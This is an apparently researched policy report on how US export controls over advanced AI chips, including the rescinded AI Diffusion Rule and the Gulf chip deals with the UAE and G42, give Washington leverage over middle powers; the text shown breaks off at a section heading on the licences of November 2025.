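# Middle powers and the use of AI chip access as leverage

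## Why a few suppliers can set terms for access to AI chips

Companies train and run modern AI models in data centres that hold thousands of specialised processors. The computing power these processors supply is called compute. An advanced AI chip is a data-centre processor powerful enough to fall under American export controls, such as Nvidia's H100 and its successors. American companies design nearly all of these chips, and the US government controls much of the trade in them, even when they are made in Taiwan and sold to customers in Asia or the Gulf. Since 2022 Washington has used that control mainly to keep advanced chips out of China. It now also gives third countries access in return for promises about security, investment and their dealings with China.

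Most of those third countries are middle powers, states that have enough money, energy, market size or position to matter in AI but depend on others for advanced chips. The United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia, India, Malaysia and Brazil are examples. Several are also swing states, which keep ties with both the United States and China and could move closer to either. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* treats this as a strategy that other countries might copy. A government courts both sides, frees up capital and electricity for data centres, and offers American companies a way around regulatory obstacles in the United States. This may win it better terms, or it may lead Washington to press it harder to choose a side.

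The United States has leverage over these countries, meaning it can obtain commitments from them by granting, delaying or withholding AI chips they cannot easily get elsewhere. Its leverage depends on how hard the chips are to make and how far American law extends.

### Who designs, makes and buys the chips

Nvidia takes 81% of the revenue from data-centre chips, according to figures from the market research firm IDC cited in Tom's Hardware's *America’s AI chip rules keep changing*. Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres, AMD sells a rival to Nvidia's, and Huawei is the main Chinese designer. These five companies account for the large majority of the world's AI compute, and four of them are American. Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's chips, called TPUs, in the third quarter of 2026, with the computing power of two million Nvidia H100s, according to *Data Insights*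 from the research group Epoch AI.

Comparing chips requires a common unit. US rules use total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 can perform about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 (1,980 × 8). The main threshold in the 2023 US rule is 4,800. Researchers more often count in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, therefore count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Both measures use figures from specification sheets, and real performance can differ.

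Chip design is only one step in the supply chain. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, scored the chain's layers on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of firms' market shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. US agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Cloud services score 1,410. High-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip, comes from three firms and scores 4,174. One firm does close to 90% of advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory into a single unit, and its share alone adds about 8,100 points (90²). The lithography machines that print the finest circuits score 10,000 because only the Dutch company ASML makes them.

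Akimitsu points out that each of these inputs makes up a small part of the finished product's cost, so a supplier that raised its price would barely change what the product sells for, while one that stopped shipping would halt production. The main danger for buyers is therefore a refusal to supply, which a government can order.

China's experience suggests that even heavy spending is slow to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. Beijing has put more than $150 billion into its chip industry since 2014 and announced up to $47.5 billion more in 2024. Yet *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), put China's 2025 output of AI chips at 1–4% of the American total and projected 1–2% for 2026. Export controls on chipmaking machines explain part of that gap, so a country free to buy the machines would do better, but it would still need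 years. Even TSMC, the experienced Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's most advanced chips, announced a factory in Arizona in May 2020 and reached volume production there only in late 2024. A newcomer would then have to win customers. According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), buyers need time to qualify a new supplier, and changing chips can mean rewriting software and retraining engineers even when the new chip has equivalent specifications.

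A few companies also buy most AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI also found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% at the start of 2024, and that Google alone held about a quarter. A middle power that wants large-scale compute must therefore either compete for the remaining chips or persuade one of these American companies to build on its soil.

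### How American law covers a chip made in Taiwan

Much of the physical work behind AI chips takes place in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. The United States controls this work through laws that apply unusually far beyond its borders.

Suppose a company in Malaysia orders Nvidia chips that TSMC has made in Taiwan. The chips may never enter the United States, so the US government would ordinarily have no say over the sale. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, can control some such sales through its foreign direct product rules. These rules apply US export law to certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology, software or tools. Many makers of advanced chips outside the United States rely on such American inputs, according to BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions,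 and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). Each rule covers only a particular combination of goods, destinations, buyers or uses.

A seller first has to classify the chip. If its total processing performance (TPP) is high enough, it falls into category 3A090, which the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added to its export control list in October 2022. Computers that contain such chips fall into category 4A090.

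Licence requirements also depend on the destination. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorts countries into groups. Country Group D:5 holds countries under a US arms embargo, including China. D:1 lists countries of national security concern, and D:4 lists countries of concern over missile technology, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia. The 2022 chip controls targeted China. In October 2023, BIS (2023) extended the licence requirement and the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips to all three groups, except for countries also on its lists of close partners. Malaysia is in none of the three groups, so under the 2023 rule alone a Malaysian-owned company could buy the chips without a US licence.

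Two buyers at the same address can face different licence requirements, because the 2023 rule depends on where a buyer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters. The Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese firm therefore counts as Chinese. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also keeps the Entity List, a register of named organisations that need a licence for controlled goods wherever they are. Sellers must also watch for what BIS calls red flags, signs that a shipment will end up with someone other than the stated customer. Diversion means moving controlled chips to a buyer or country for which BIS has not authorised them.

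When an export requires a licence, which is government permission for that particular export, BIS reviews the application and presumes denial for D:5 countries. For the other two groups it presumes approval, unless the buyer's parent company is in a D:5 country. Officials still have considerable room to bargain when approval is presumed, because they can delay the decision and attach conditions on the buyer.

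The licence requirement therefore gives Washington something to trade. Just Security notes that American negotiators in the Gulf in 2025 could offer relief from an existing restriction, and suggests that officials seeking similar bargains elsewhere might first have to impose similar restrictions. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have imposed them on most of the world, but BIS never enforced it and formally rescinded it in November 2026. A new rule on five countries and on remote access came into force the same month.

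Remote access means using chips in another country over a network, without importing them. This is awkward for a system built around shipments, because an engineer in Shanghai who rents a server in Malaysia moves no goods across any border. The researcher Lennart Heim said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that nobody needs an AI chip in the basement to use one, because "you can dial in remotely".

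### Where the compute is

Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, with 14% in China and under 5% in the European Union. China's share depends heavily on the unit of measurement. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts it at about 11% by electrical capacity but only about 5% in H100-equivalents, because Chinese chips need more power for the same work.

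Outside these three, AI computing power is thinly spread, with a few large exceptions. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, cites University of Oxford researchers who found that only 32 countries host data centres with the computing power that advanced AI needs. But Epoch AI's satellite-based survey ranks DayOne's 473-megawatt Nusajaya site in Johor, Malaysia, as the fifth-largest AI data centre in the world by power, behind four American ones. Companies and governments have also announced gigawatt-scale projects that add up to 5 gigawatts in the UAE, 3.5 in Saudi Arabia, 5 in India and 2.5 in Brazil, though projects of this size are often scaled back or delayed. The Europe 2031 forecasters expect everyone outside the United States, China and Europe to hold around 11% of world compute by the end of the decade.

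Counting data centers by location overstates how much control host countries have over AI compute. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) reports that the United States and China control about 90% of the compute behind frontier AI. Most other states use it through cloud services whose terms a foreign firm or regulator can change. Hosting does bring some power, since, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out, a government can tax, inspect and regulate a company that has sunk capital into its territory far more easily than one that serves it from another continent. But the chips in those data centers, and often the models, are still foreign.

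### Where leverage comes from and how it ages

The best-known account of this kind of power is *Weaponised interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. They observe that global networks tend to grow lopsided because newcomers gain most by connecting to whatever node everyone else already uses, so traffic runs through a few hubs. A state can use a hub as a weapon if it has legal authority over it and domestic institutions able to exercise that authority. It can then watch what passes through (the panopticon effect) or shut others out (the chokepoint effect). The United States and its allies could do both in financial messaging, but on the internet American agencies could only gather information, because they had no domestic institutions that would let them cut other countries off.

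Farrell and Newman tested their theory on finance and the internet, but the chip trade also meets both their conditions. The leading designers are American companies, the direct product rules extend US authority to factories abroad, and BIS is an institution set up to restrict exports. Officials also learn from licence applications who is buying what. The theory fits chips imperfectly, because Farrell and Newman separate network power from bilateral dependence, in which a country lacks a substitute supplier, and chip leverage is a mixture of the two. Nvidia's hold on software developers is a network effect, while the shortage of other chips is a form of bilateral dependence.

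Farrell and Newman argue that networks may change in the long run but reinforce themselves over the short and medium term. The short term matters most to a government deciding where to get chips next year. They are answering an older liberal view that dependence runs both ways and that lopsided networks even out. That view partly fits chips. American designers cannot do without Asian factories and memory makers, and *If Compute is the New Oil*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the number of separate chokepoints (chips, software, energy, data centres) rules out the sort of dominance that an oil embargo once gave.

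How much that government will concede depends on its next-best option. Let *V* be the value to it of American chips, *W* the value of the best alternative, and *c* the value of what it gives up to meet the conditions. It is no worse off accepting as long as *V* − *c* is at least *W*, so the most that Washington can extract is *V* − *W*. The analyst Chris McGuire told Tom's Hardware that the alternative to American AI chips is "no AI chips", which implies that *W* is close to zero. Huawei's exports, small so far, are the main reason to doubt that this will last. For now, Washington loses little by refusing a sale. According to Europe 2031, the supply chain is already working near full capacity wherever the chips go, so a chip withheld from one country can go to another buyer.

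Even a delay in chip deliveries can be costly for the buyer. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a 100-megawatt American data centre worth about $10 billion over its life and found that opening three months late would cost about $178 million, and a year late about $543 million. They were considering delays in getting electricity and permits, but a data centre without chips earns nothing either. Chips also become less competitive as the next generation arrives, which is why the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) urges Washington to set a fixed time between approval and delivery.

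Once the chips arrive, they are in the host country's territory and continue to work whether or not the host keeps its promises. According to Just Security, Washington could then limit or withdraw licences, while a Gulf government could freeze payments, return to Chinese suppliers or, at the extreme, seize the chips.

Once chips are delivered, a supplier's remaining leverage comes from what the buyer will need later. Epoch AI estimates that world AI computing capacity grew about 2.6-fold in a year. If that pace held, a country that bought no more chips would see its share of the total fall to 38% of its starting level after one year and to 15% after two. Replacing broken chips also requires new exports. The 2024 BIS rule puts software keys, the codes that unlock a program or a piece of hardware, under the same controls as the product they unlock, including keys that renew an existing licence.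 BIS mainly had chip-design programs in mind, but the wording is broader. AI models also need frequent updates, so a copy running in a local data centre falls behind once its developer stops supplying them.

This later leverage is weaker in that it works only on a host that expects to want more American chips. It would fade if hardware progress slowed or a Chinese product became good enough.

### What Washington can ask for

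Conditions on chips fall into a few broad kinds, which differ a good deal in how easily anyone can check them.

| Kind of commitment | What the buyer or host does | How Washington can check |
|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | Establishes who rents the chips, including users abroad, and refuses barred ones | Audits of customer records; shell companies can defeat them |
| Physical and cyber security | Guards the site, accounts for each chip and protects stored models | Inspections and technical tests |
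| Removal of Chinese equipment | Takes Huawei and other Chinese hardware out of data centres or networks | Inspections, though a separate network elsewhere may escape them |
| Limits on ties with China | Restricts investment in Chinese chip and AI firms, or joint projects with them | Company filings and intelligence |
| Investment | Puts money into American data centres or other industries | Spending is visible, but slow and easy to relabel |
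| Diplomatic support | Joins US-led groups or backs US positions | Public, and cheap to reverse |
| AI safety duties | Tests models for dangerous abilities, reports incidents, restricts some uses | Requires access to models and developers as well as to chips |

The first three, with some of the fourth, are what officials usually mean by security conditions. They protect against diversion of chips, access by barred users, and theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In May 2025, Just Security could not yet say which of these conditions the Gulf deals contained or what the penalties for a breach would be. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* went further and proposed tying continued access to limits on Saudi and Emirati investment in Chinese chip and AI companies. War on the Rocks argued more broadly that such terms can crowd out Chinese platforms,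 but warned that unenforced arrangements could become a channel for the adversaries they are meant to exclude.

Washington's control also depends on who operates the data centre. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from Georgetown University's CSET, found that the Saudi and Emirati partnerships vary widely in how much operational control the American side keeps. American operators are subject to American law wherever they work, and *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (2025) describes them as jurisdictional "hooks" into data centres abroad that can keep records and check how customers use the machines. If the operator is local, Washington depends on the host government to do that work or let someone else do it.

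Safety duties are the least suited to a chip licence. BIS can count processors and name forbidden customers, but whether a model helps its users build a weapon depends on how the developer trains and tests it, which may happen in another country. Host countries may also want their own rules. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the countries that supply the infrastructure to have a substantial say over which safety evaluations a model must pass, and those countries might not choose the ones Washington prefers.

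## The AI Diffusion Rule: chip limits for most of the world

The US government once tried to set its conditions for chip exports in a single rule for the whole world. The Bureau of Industry and Security published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, so its limits never blocked a sale. The rule is still the fullest public account of what American officials wanted in return for chips and how many chips they would allow in exchange.

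### Who fell into which group

The controls of 2022 and 2023 required licences for advanced chips going to particular countries or to companies based there. The new rule required a licence by default for every sale abroad, even to Britain or Japan. BIS widened its foreign direct product rule to match, so a chip made in Taiwan came under American law wherever it was going. Exemptions then determined which buyers could get chips without a licence.

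Companies based in eighteen allied countries and territories could go on buying without a licence: Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand, Canada, the United Kingdom, Norway and ten European Union members (Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Sweden, Denmark and Finland). BIS said it had chosen places whose governments had measures against diversion and whose companies would use AI in ways that served American and allied interests. Buyers had to certify that they would not pass the chips to companies from outside the group, or rent them to such companies for training the most advanced models. China, the rest of Country Group D:5 and Macau stayed under the existing presumption of denial.

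All other countries were in the middle group, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, Malaysia, Brazil, Israel, Poland and Switzerland. The UAE and Saudi Arabia had needed licences since 2023, so the main change for them was a limit on quantity. For Malaysia and Poland, the licence requirement itself was new. The rule divided the European Union, since only ten of its 27 members were among the eighteen allies. It also took account of where a company's ultimate parent had its headquarters, as the 2023 rule had done for China. A data-centre company in Frankfurt, for example, could not use the allies' exemption if its ultimate parent was based in Warsaw or Zurich.

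### How many chips a middle-group country could buy

A buyer in the middle group could order up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. BIS applied this limit to the ultimate parent company, so a conglomerate could not claim a separate allowance for each subsidiary. The seller had to notify BIS and could not ship through a distributor.

Larger orders needed a licence. BIS would normally approve licences until a country had received a total of 790 million TPP, about 50,000 H100s, from 2025 to 2027, and would refuse them after that. India and Luxembourg had the same limit. It equals 0.25 per cent of Epoch AI's estimate of the AI compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

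Dividing TPP by 16 gives the number of trillions of 16-bit operations a chip can do each second, and 16-bit numbers have been a common format for training. The country limit of 790 million TPP therefore comes to about 4.9 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. At full speed, a cluster of that size would need about 23 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, the point at which the rule began to control a model's weights. At a third of full speed it would need ten weeks. A buyer with 1,700 H100s would need nearly two years even at full speed. The country limit thus allowed one serious training run if the country put all its chips in one place, but it left no room to keep up with developers whose clusters were growing every year.

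A government could double its country's limit by assuring Washington that it would protect the chips in line with American security interests. BIS left the content of these assurances to negotiations led by the State and Commerce Departments, and its list of countries that had given them was blank when the rule was published. Exporters who wanted to exceed the limit were to name officials in the buyer's government whom Washington could approach, which gave buyers a reason to press their governments for a deal.

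The other way past the limit was for a company to become a "validated end user", meaning an authorised data-centre operator. American and allied companies could apply for a universal authorisation covering data centres anywhere outside D:5 and Macau. A company with this authorisation could put up to 25% of its AI computing power in the middle group and up to 7% in any one country there, and American companies had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. Epoch AI estimates that Google held about five million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Seven per cent of that is 350,000, or seven times the default limit for a country.

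Companies from the middle group could apply for national authorisations, each covering one country. Their limits rose each quarter, and BIS set them about twelve months behind the cluster size it expected the leading developers to need.

| Route for a middle-group country | Limit in TPP | Approximate H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a licence, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
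| Ordinary licences, per country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same, after government assurances | up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| National authorisation, per company per country, start of 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| National authorisation, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| National authorisation, end of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 |
| National authorisation, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

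Several companies could hold national authorisations in the same country, and their chips did not count against the country's limit. Three such companies could together have brought nearly a million H100s into a country by 2027. The 50,000 limit, which drew most of the attention, therefore mainly restricted buyers who did not accept the full security conditions.

BIS's guidelines made a national authorisation depend on an arrangement between the US government and the company's own, and companies could lose their status if either government cancelled it. A firm in Riyadh or Kuala Lumpur could meet every technical standard and still be refused because its government had not reached an arrangement with Washington.

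### What an authorised data centre had to promise

The physical and digital standards came largely from the US government's own practice. Data centres had to meet FedRAMP High, the US standard for cloud services holding the government's most sensitive unclassified data, and an outside assessor had to attest to this every year. BIS allowed no windows in the server core. Sites needed either roving guards around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a fifteen-minute response. Operators also had to have procedures against the seizure of chips, presumably by host governments as well as thieves. BIS deferred the main cybersecurity and staff-vetting standards until January 2026.

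Operators would report twice a year how many chips they had at each site, including any they had lost, broken or resold, and allow audits of their records and buildings. Applicants for a national authorisation also had to give BIS a list of their customers and explain how they could show that the chips had stayed in the country. BIS suggested measuring how long a chip takes to exchange signals with nearby secure servers. Because signals cannot travel faster than light, a quick reply limits how far away the chip can be.

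Many of the other requirements concerned China. An operator had to remove its dependence on advanced chips and networking equipment from companies based in D:5 countries, disclose joint ventures with such companies, and report all but very small Chinese shareholdings. It had to refuse unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the Chinese state or military. The operator, its parent and its subsidiaries also had to follow the American rules on investment in Chinese technology as if they were American companies. For an Emirati or Indian conglomerate, this could have meant changing investments unrelated to the data centre.

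BIS also restricted what operators could do with the chips. They could run advanced models for customers and adapt them within limits, but could not train a model above the control threshold in a middle-group country. They were responsible for preventing the use of their machines for unlawful surveillance and censorship, but did not have to test models for dangerous abilities.

### The control on model weights

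Controlling chips achieves less if someone can copy a model trained on them. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips and several months, but a thief can copy its weights to ordinary storage and send them anywhere, and getting them back would be almost impossible. BIS therefore required a licence to export the weights of any unpublished model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, with a presumption of denial for companies from outside the allied group. American and allied companies could keep their own weights in a middle-group country if the facility met the main security standards.

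The control did not cover open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, or closed models weaker than the best open one. The second exemption was sensible, since there is little reason to steal a model inferior to a free one, but it meant the control would cover fewer models whenever open developers caught up. Customers abroad could still use the most advanced American models over the internet.

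BIS also claimed authority over model weights that foreign developers trained abroad on American-controlled chips, using the same logic as the foreign direct product rule for chips. An Indian company that trained a closed model above the threshold on Nvidia processors in India would have needed American permission to send its own model to a partner in Dubai.

### The case for the rule and the objections

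BIS argued that licensing only some destinations had left gaps, because Chinese companies had been buying chips through subsidiaries in countries where sellers needed no licence. A worldwide requirement would let officials see where large quantities were going. Earlier controls aimed to keep even small numbers of chips from hostile militaries, but the bureau now also worried about large clusters anywhere, since a model trained in a friendly but poorly secured country could end up in China or with a terrorist group. Releasing the largest clusters and the best model weights in stages would give governments time to understand each generation of models and develop protections before the next one spread. BIS accepted that a blanket ban would do harm, because other countries would find uses for AI that American firms would miss, and because American developers might need large clusters abroad.

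Nvidia objected that the rule would manipulate market outcomes and undermine American leadership, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). The first objection has some merit, because a formula that let Google place 350,000 H100-equivalents in Malaysia while unauthorised Malaysian buyers competed for 50,000 would have decided part of the market in advance. The second is harder to judge, because it depends on whether buyers who reached a limit could have turned to a Chinese supplier, and Huawei's exports were small. BIS had tried to limit the rule's burden by exempting small orders and chips still being manufactured, and it expected only about 800 additional filings. That figure does not include the cost of waiting, which can be high for a data centre.

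In January 2025, two members of the European Commission, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said they were concerned that the rule limited only some EU member states. They called the EU an economic opportunity for the United States and said it posed no security risk. Governments in the middle group had a similar complaint about their status, which the Trump administration later adopted. The rule offered no procedure for joining the eighteen, although a country could double its limit and its companies could go far beyond it by accepting the security conditions. Poland, a NATO ally, could have met every demand and still been grouped with countries that had no alliance with the United States.

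### From non-enforcement to rescission

On 13 May 2025 Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told its officials not to enforce the rule. The bureau's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) objected mainly that the rule would have stifled American innovation with burdensome requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". BIS promised a replacement without giving a date. On the same day it issued guidance on Huawei's chips, the use of American chips to train Chinese models, and diversion. Kharon interpreted this guidance as a narrower focus on China's access. Nvidia welcomed the rescission.

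The replacement took eighteen months, and the old rule remained in the regulations throughout. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine the announcement. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision of 12 May 2026, concluded that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect, and that the blanket promise not to enforce it was itself a rule that the department should have sent to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury advised clients to keep checking their sales against the Diffusion Rule, since the government has five years to bring a case.

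By not enforcing the rule, BIS also weakened the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad, which almost nobody wanted to lose. In January 2025 it had removed the most powerful chips from that requirement because the new worldwide requirement would cover them. Once BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, it was unclear whether anything still prevented a Chinese company's branch in Malaysia, for example, from buying those chips.

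NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* traces the gap to the May 2025 announcement and notes that nobody knows how many chips went through it. On 31 May 2026 BIS published guidance confirming that such sales need a licence, though data centres could keep using chips they already had. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that Trump administration officials disputed that there had ever been a gap. Their claim is hard to accept given the text of the January 2025 amendments, unless the worldwide requirement still applied to Chinese buyers while BIS was publicly ignoring it for everyone else.

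The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally ended the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also introduced new licence requirements for five countries and for remote access. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the category for model weights, but kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for chips. The United States therefore still has jurisdiction over foreign-made chips, although the limits this jurisdiction was meant to support are gone.

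### What the withdrawal cost

It is hard to say how much was lost, because BIS never tried the system. No government had a chance to earn the higher limit, and BIS never learned whether it could check guard patrols and staff records in dozens of countries. A uniform limit for countries as different as India and Luxembourg would probably not have survived the first annual review.

Still, no other American measure has tied chips to security standards so openly. Any company could read the conditions, work out what they would cost and see how many chips it would get, between 40,000 and 320,000 H100s depending on the year. Its competitors in the same group would have faced the same terms. When governments negotiate separately, outsiders may not learn what the conditions are, as Just Security found with the Gulf deals of May 2025.

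The published terms would also have constrained the US government. Having promised to approve a country's first 50,000 H100s in most cases, it could not easily have withheld them to win a trade concession, and companies seeking authorisation had no duty to invest in the United States. The law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* noted that new restrictions might give the administration leverage in trade and other negotiations. A government that wants such leverage has good reason to prefer discretion to a fixed schedule. But to get a large allocation under the Diffusion Rule, a company mainly had to meet security requirements and keep its distance from China. Officials negotiating a broader deal can accept weaker security in exchange for money or diplomatic support.

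## The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia: chips in return for investment and distance from China

Washington first bargained over chips one country at a time in the Gulf. The UAE and Saudi Arabia already needed licences before the Diffusion Rule, so American officials still had something to offer them after the United States stopped enforcing it. The UAE has gained more than Saudi Arabia, though it started from a worse position. In January 2024 the chairman of a House committee urged the US Commerce Department to consider putting G42, the UAE's leading AI company, on the Entity List. In July 2026 the department let G42 buy American AI chips without a licence.

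### G42 gives up its Chinese suppliers

G42 is an Abu Dhabi company that builds data centres, develops AI models and rents out computing power through its subsidiary Core42. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security adviser. Until late 2023, G42 worked with both American and Chinese companies. It had agreements with Microsoft and OpenAI, and Huawei supplied it with servers and other data-centre equipment. *‘We cannot work with both sides’* (Confino, 2023) also lists ties to the Chinese genomics company BGI and about $100 million of shares in ByteDance, which owns TikTok.

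In November 2023 the New York Times reported that American officials had warned G42 and Emirati intelligence about these ties. The officials feared that China was using the company to spy on the United States, and that G42 might give China access to advanced AI and to Americans' genetic data. A week or so later G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company would phase out Huawei hardware because it could not get closer to its American partners while keeping the Chinese ones. He also told the Financial Times that the Chinese firms were "not leaders in this domain", so G42 was making a fairly small concession by giving up the weaker supplier to keep the stronger one.

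Xiao's promise did not satisfy the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Its *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024) alleged that Xiao ran or was affiliated with a network of companies that supported the Chinese military, and asked the Commerce Department to examine whether G42 belonged on the Entity List. G42 denied the alleged connections two days later. By mid-February it had sold its Chinese investments, according to Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* (2024), and the committee's chairman, Mike Gallagher, welcomed the sale.

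It is less clear how fully G42 gave up its Chinese investments. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that a fund overseen by Sheikh Tahnoon took them over, and his private investment firm is G42's parent company. The sale removed the Chinese shares from G42's books but left them under Tahnoon's oversight. For data centre security, this matters less than the removal of Huawei's servers, because a shareholding does not give anyone access to a machine room. It is a greater concern for anyone worried about where G42's owner sees his long-term interests.

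### Microsoft's investment and the assurance agreement

Microsoft (2024) announced in April 2024 that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to move its data platform to Microsoft's cloud. Fortune (2024) reported that Tarun Chhabra, a technology adviser at the White House, welcomed the deal in June because it had pushed out Huawei.

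The investment came with an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, this is a contract between two companies, which wrote it in consultation with both governments. It served in place of a direct agreement between the United States and the UAE on transfers of sensitive technology, which did not exist when Nellis described the contract in May 2024 in *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key U.S. chips and AI technology abroad*.

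Microsoft has disclosed some of the terms of its agreement with G42. G42 must identify who uses Microsoft's technology and must not let Chinese firms train AI models on it. Microsoft keeps ownership of its equipment even in a data centre that G42 built. If G42 breaks the agreement, Microsoft can impose financial penalties and enforce them through arbitration in London, so it could pursue G42's assets in many countries without relying on Emirati courts. Microsoft later added that the agreement requires both companies to meet or exceed American standards on cyber and physical security, export controls, data protection and responsible AI.

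The companies have not published the text. Michael McCaul, who then chaired the House foreign affairs committee, complained that Congress had not received a full briefing and doubted that the safeguards would stop Chinese espionage. Talal Al Kaissi, a G42 executive, replied that the company had made a commercial decision to work with American partners and knew it would have to follow their rules. Smith called the Commerce Secretary's role in approving the next steps "informal".

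The obvious weakness of private enforcement here is that Microsoft is supposed to police a company that it partly owns, supplies and helps to direct. But Microsoft also has reason to be strict, because it could lose its own export licences and a leak from Abu Dhabi would hurt its business far beyond the Gulf.

The second phase Smith described would have gone beyond chips to model weights. No method then existed to keep weights encrypted while a model was running. Microsoft was considering a "vault within a vault", a separate part of the data centre with restricted physical access.

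The agreement did not bring chips quickly, because American officials held up the licences over worries about China. Axios reported only in December 2024 that they had been cleared. By November 2025, Microsoft had built up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s in the UAE under licences from the Biden administration. Licences approved in September 2025, with what Microsoft called updated and stringent safeguards, allowed the equivalent of another 60,400. An A100 has a little under a third of the TPP of its successor, the H100. If Microsoft's figures are based on TPP, the two amounts total about 26,000 H100s, half of what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed the whole country by default.

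### The campus agreement of May 2025

President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, two days after his administration dropped the Diffusion Rule. The US and UAE governments announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus there. Lennart Heim, then at the RAND Corporation, estimated that it could support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, more than any other project announced by then (The National, 2025). Under a preliminary agreement, the UAE could import 500,000 advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42.

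For most of the campus, the UAE would therefore supply the site, the power and much of the capital, and American companies would use the machines. The US Commerce Department said the computing power would be reserved for "US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers", meaning the largest American cloud companies and others that pass a check. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, expected Microsoft to be first in line and expected the hyperscalers to use G42's share of the chips too. It said the campus would help ease America's shortage of compute.

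In return, the UAE promised to invest in the United States. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said that it would pay for American AI infrastructure "at least as large and powerful as that in the UAE". IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center* reports this alongside a broader Emirati commitment to invest more than $1.4 trillion in the United States. Taken literally, Sacks's statement would mean the UAE paying for 5 gigawatts of American data centres, which would cost around $190 billion at the price Epoch AI estimates for the first part of the Abu Dhabi campus.

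The governments also said they would work together on customer checks as a security measure. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said that "American companies will operate the data centres", as quoted in TechRepublic's *In ‘Major Milestone,’ US and UAE Team Up*. Neither government said who would inspect the campus or what would happen to the chips if the UAE broke its commitments.

The first large project on the site is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster for OpenAI. In *Introducing Stargate UAE*, OpenAI listed G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners and promised the first 200 megawatts in 2026. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI to operate new AI cluster in Abu Dhabi’s Stargate UAE project*, G42 builds the cluster, OpenAI and Oracle run it, and Cisco provides cybersecurity and connectivity. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* says G42 probably also owns the chips.

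This division of roles gives Washington legal power over the operators. But the building is in the UAE, and an Emirati company owns it and probably the processors. If the Emirati government decided to keep the processors, the operators could do little about it.

### The licences of November 2025

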